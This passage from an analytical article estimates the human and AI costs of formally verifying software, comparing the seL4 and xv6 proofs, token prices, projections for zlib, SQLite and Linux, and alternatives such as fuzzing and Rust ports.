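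| 100-fold | 1.9 million | 375 million |

Under the square law, a hundredfold speed-up lets the project verify only ten times as much code. Verifying Linux within the budget would take a speed-up of about 43,000 times, compared with about 11 times under proportional growth. Which law is right therefore matters more than whether AI speeds up the work 10-fold or 100-fold.

The evidence for the square law is thin. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of the field, describes the studies behind all three findings, and each study relies on seL4. The second finding comes from *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (2015), by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues. They examined 15,018 individual lemmas from seL4 and a public archive of Isabelle proofs, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. The sample is large, but it doesn't show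 how total effort grows from one system to a larger one.

The difference matters because a larger system may have more lemmas rather than longer ones. If a statement of length 10 needs 100 lines of proof, ten such statements need 1,000 lines, while a single statement of length 100 needs 10,000. If a system grows by adding lemmas of the same length, proof effort therefore grows only in proportion to its size. But a short statement can depend on many definitions. The main xv6 theorem depends on 630, directly or indirectly, and the main theorem of a larger system would probably depend on more.

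### How modular design could break the square law

Suppose engineers could divide Linux into 4,000 modules, each the size of seL4 and each with a short specification that hides its internal workings. At 20 person-years per module, proving them all would take 80,000 person-years, the same as under proportional growth. Engineers would also have to prove that the modules work together. If any module could disturb any other, there would be nearly 8 million pairs to check, and something like the square law would return. If each module depended on only ten others, there would be 40,000 connections to check.

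The xv6 proof is organised this way at a smaller scale. Each function has its own specification, and its proof relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 445,970 lines for the function proofs and only 3,288 to link them. This is encouraging, but another 145,938 lines describe data and rules that the functions share. Changing existing specifications and invariants was the slowest part of the project, because each change could affect many files.

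*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) cites a similar experience from members of the seL4 team, who found that the interfaces between parts of a proof are rarely small or stable. They still managed to divide the work between people. Linux's developers didn't choose its internal boundaries to suit a proof, so the growth for Linux probably lies between the two laws, though nobody has verified a system large enough to show where.

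### Comparing the formula with xv6

For xv6's 6,657 lines, the formula predicts about 9 person-years. The two authors took 102 days, which is at most 0.56 person-years counting calendar days, or about 0.9 counting 230 working days to a person-year. The work therefore went roughly 10 to 16 times faster than predicted. In April 2026, the resilience article had given a 3- to 10-fold speed-up as the most plausible over the next few years.

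This comparison is loose, partly because the two theorems differ. The 20 person-years for seL4 also include about 9 for tools and libraries, and without these the speed-up falls to between 5- and 9-fold. The formula counts lines but ignores their difficulty, so it may well underestimate the effort people would have needed for a kernel like xv6.

xv6 can't settle which law is right, either, because it is smaller than seL4. Proportional growth would have predicted 13 person-years, which is not very different from 9. A useful test would need a program many times larger than seL4.

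The same uncertainty affects comparisons of proof length. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) points out that a ratio of two quantities is meaningful only if they grow in proportion. If proofs grow with the square of the specification's size, the ratio of proof to code will be higher for a large system than for a small one, even if the teams verifying them are equally efficient.

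### The price of the xv6 proof without a subscription

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions and also paid to rent several computers. A subscription has a flat price, so this figure is a poor guide to what the same work would cost a company that pays by the token, the small unit of text AI companies use to measure usage.

*EconCSLib* (2026), a paper about using AI to write out economics research in Lean, estimates the cost of its agents' work by applying OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.5 from 1 June 2026 to the tokens they used. At those rates, work done on a $200-a-month subscription would have cost about $16,400. The table applies the same rates to xv6. The xv6 agents ran on Claude models, whose prices may differ, so the result is only a rough guide.

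| Tokens in the xv6 project | Number | Rate per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2.5 billion | $5 | $12,500 |
| Cached input | 171.8 billion | $0.50 | $85,900 |
| Output | 235.3 million | $30 | $7,100 |
| Total | | | about $105,500 |

Most of the bill is for text the model had already processed. An agent sends its conversation back to the model at every step, and the xv6 agents sent an average of about 356,000 tokens for each message they produced. The provider caches the earlier text and charges a tenth of the normal rate for it. Without that discount, the total would be close to $880,000. About 9 per cent of the sessions are missing from the records, so the true total with the discount may be nearer $116,000.

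Even at this price, the researchers' time probably cost more than the AI. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, their time cost between $140,000 and $220,000, which brings the total with the AI to roughly $250,000 to $330,000. At the same rate, the 20 person-years for seL4 would cost $5 million.

Upkeep was cheap by comparison. Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured 25 updates to new versions of xv6, which together took 1.8 per cent of the agents' time. If token use was proportional to time, each update cost about $76 on average. Donaldson recalls that adding one feature to seL4 took around a person-year of re-verification by hand. Most of the xv6 updates were much smaller than that feature, but the difference in cost is still very large.

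The next table extends both projects to larger programs, in person-years of human work.

| Program | Lines | From seL4, proportional | From seL4, square law | From xv6, proportional | From xv6, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | 55,000 | 110 | 605 | 5 | 38 |
| SQLite (a database) | 156,000 | 312 | 4,870 | 13 | 307 |
| Linux | 40 million | 80,000 | 320 million | 3,400 | 20 million |

For zlib, a company could afford any of the four figures in the last two pairs of columns, except perhaps the largest, and AI turns a major programme into an ordinary project. For Linux, the tokens alone would cost about $630 million under proportional growth, which a government could pay, but $3.8 trillion under the square law, which nobody would pay.

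### HighVoltage and other reported costs

Few other projects have published their costs. Google DeepMind did not disclose what its Signal proof cost, according to UA.News. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool built by Chuyue Sun and colleagues completed a verification project on Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, and that a similar task had taken three specialists five months. At $250,000 per person-year, those specialists would have cost over $300,000. This comparison is a weak basis for expecting similar savings elsewhere, since the magazine doesn't explain how much of the earlier work the tool could reuse.

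HighVoltage is a more deliberate test of the cost. The Center for AI, Security and Technology at RAND, an American research organisation, conceived and funded it. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the target is about 1,200 lines of C in the Linux kernel that carry out the handshake of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted network connections. Researchers had already proved the WireGuard protocol's design secure, but HighVoltage concerns the code that people run.

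Galois and the AI company Math, Inc. are each trying to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe, and they hope to do it in days or weeks instead of person-years. Galois is using Rocq with established tools for verifying C, while Math, Inc. is using Lean with newer tools. If they fail, they plan to publish an account of exactly what stopped them. The project description from late August 2026 reports no results.

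A success would be good evidence about deployed C code, and having two teams prove the same code would allow an unusually direct comparison of tools. But a success wouldn't show much about how costs grow with program size, because Linux is about 33,000 times as long as this 1,200-line program. The square law predicts only three and a half months of work for a program of that size, even without AI. That seems too low, since Galois says a modest codebase often takes experts years, so the formula is probably a poor guide to small programs too.

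### Bug-finding, testing and memory-safe languages

AI can look for bugs at a tiny fraction of these prices. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that builds a formal model of a program's behaviour and has a model checker search it for faults. Checking each of 48 systems took between 1.4 and 9.9 hours and cost $19 to $168, with a median of $57. At list price, the xv6 tokens would cost as much as about 1,850 checks at that median. The cost depended more on a system's complexity than on its length, which is another reason to distrust estimates based on lines of code.

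Fuzzing has a longer record on large programs. Donaldson worked mainly on formal methods for twelve years, during which someone joked about how short the verified program in one of his group's papers was. He then turned to fuzzing because it "just works". In projects with millions of lines of code, he found bugs that developers quickly confirmed and fixed. He warns that the number of bugs a fuzzer finds depends partly on how thoroughly others have already tested the program. A search that finds nothing may therefore mean that the program is good, or that the easy bugs are gone.

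Memory-safe languages are closer to a proof because they rule out a whole class of errors. The AI work for Bun's port to Rust cost 31 cents a line, against about $16 a line for the xv6 proof at list prices. Porting all of Linux would cost around $12 million at Bun's rate, and more in practice because kernels need many `unsafe` blocks and the port would need repairs. But if memory errors cause 70 per cent of serious vulnerabilities, as Wallach says of Chrome and Windows, a port should usually come before a full proof of correctness.

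The case for paying more for a proof is that searches for flaws have to be repeated as attackers improve. If a program has 100 exploitable flaws and today's best model finds 95 of them, fixing those protects the owner well against attackers who use the same model, but next year's model may find the other five. A proof that the program never reads or writes outside its memory still holds against later models, as long as its assumptions are true. This advantage is greatest for programs that rarely change and that many attackers want to break into.

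Will Wilson of Antithesis, whose tests found defects in verified code, also objects that a proof doesn't protect anyone from hardware failures or users' mistakes. Symbolic Software (2026) reports an incident that supports his point about testing. In November 2025, Filippo Valsorda found that a cryptographic library known for its proofs generated different keys from the same starting value on two kinds of computer. The fault was in a fallback routine that nobody had verified. Running the library on both machines and comparing the results costs almost nothing, so owners of verified software should keep testing it.

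*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the much stronger claim that, at AI speed, proofs save more work than they create. Its author, working evenings and weekends, directed AI agents that designed a network and submitted it for manufacture as a chip within weeks. He found that the agents' output was usable only because it was checked by proof. If that is generally true, developers should subtract the reviewing and debugging that a proof saves from the work of producing it. For now the evidence is one project by someone with decades of experience in formal reasoning.

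### Whether people with better tools could do it

People have verified seL4, CompCert and other important components without AI. Concurrent kernels don't always require AI either. Kaashoek and Zeldovich mention CertiKOS, an earlier multicore kernel that people verified by hand, although its machine model was simpler than theirs.

Good tools can make verification routine if the programs are simple enough. *How we prevent conflicts in authoritative DNS configuration using formal verification* (Larisch, Ahmad and Fayed) describes how the internet company Cloudflare checks the small programs that choose which network address to return when someone looks up a website. Engineers write these programs in a special-purpose language, and a model checker examines all of them before any change goes live. The designers of several research kernels used a similar method, restricting what the kernel could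 do until a solver could complete the proof automatically, which meant giving up concurrency.

This works less well for ordinary software. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced users of Dafny, the language AWS used for its authorisation engine, and report that tools of this kind are still rarely used because they take so much effort. According to Donaldson, the AWS engineers found that their proofs became more fragile as the code grew, and that this eventually delayed releases. Fully automatic tools face a more basic limit because the number of states they must consider usually grows exponentially with the number of components. Donaldson doubts that AI changes this limit, though agents can repair fragile proofs and build the missing tools.

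Very few people can also write such proofs, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, by what Kleppmann calls a wild guess. Even if effort grows only in proportion to code size, 300 experts working at seL4's pace would need about 267 years to verify Linux. Tools ten times better and ten times as many experts would cut this to less than three years, so AI is not required in principle. But even with its existing tools and experience, the seL4 team expected to save only about two thirds of the effort on a second kernel. Verifying a whole stack within a decade therefore looks unrealistic without AI. If the square law is right, it looks unrealistic even with AI, unless engineers first divide the software into more independent parts.

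### How capable the AI would have to be

Expert opinion about AI's limits has quickly become outdated. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) estimated that its method would save 71 per cent of human effort on seL4's theorems, making the work about three and a half times faster. The estimate comes from giving the system the opening lines of expert proofs and having it finish them. A month later, *PROMISE* (2026) described AI methods as still far from handling large verification projects, but the xv6 proof was finished by October.

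Current models are already good enough for much of the proof work, and for those tasks cheaper models would help more than more capable ones. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the most capable Claude model, Fable, to direct large changes, but found the less capable Opus and Sonnet adequate for proving well-defined statements. Donaldson, who had never used Lean, made rapid progress on a sizeable proof with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

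Stronger models would make the most difference in design. The xv6 agents first described the file system in terms of the bytes in individual disk blocks, which made every specification long and fragile. They could finish the proofs only after the researchers made them introduce files and directories as separate concepts. On several other tasks, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again. Three of these tasks took three attempts.

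Not all of this requires a stronger model. One agent had been stuck for two days on a proof about the disk cache, so the researchers asked two others to review its plans. The three agents passed the design back and forth about ten times in a few hours, and the first agent then finished the proof in about two hours. Kaashoek and Zeldovich say that in every failed attempt, they had not fully understood the problem themselves.

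That human share limits how much work AI can save. If people still had to do a tenth of the work that seL4 required, even free and instantaneous proofs would make the whole job only ten times faster, and Linux would take 8,000 person-years if effort grows in proportion to code size. Reducing the work much further requires AI that can choose the abstractions and divide up a system nobody fully understands. This is the best argument that verifying a whole stack needs AI more capable than today's.

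Donaldson is now working on a harder test, the Keystone project, which is funded by the British research agency ARIA and aims to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. The system is large but has an unusually clear specification, because the model's next word is a mathematical function of its stored numbers and the preceding text. He expects that with AI, many more people will know enough to use formal methods but fewer will have deep expertise, since people learn partly by being stuck. If he is right, experts who can guide agents through a difficult design may become scarcer just as demand for them grows.
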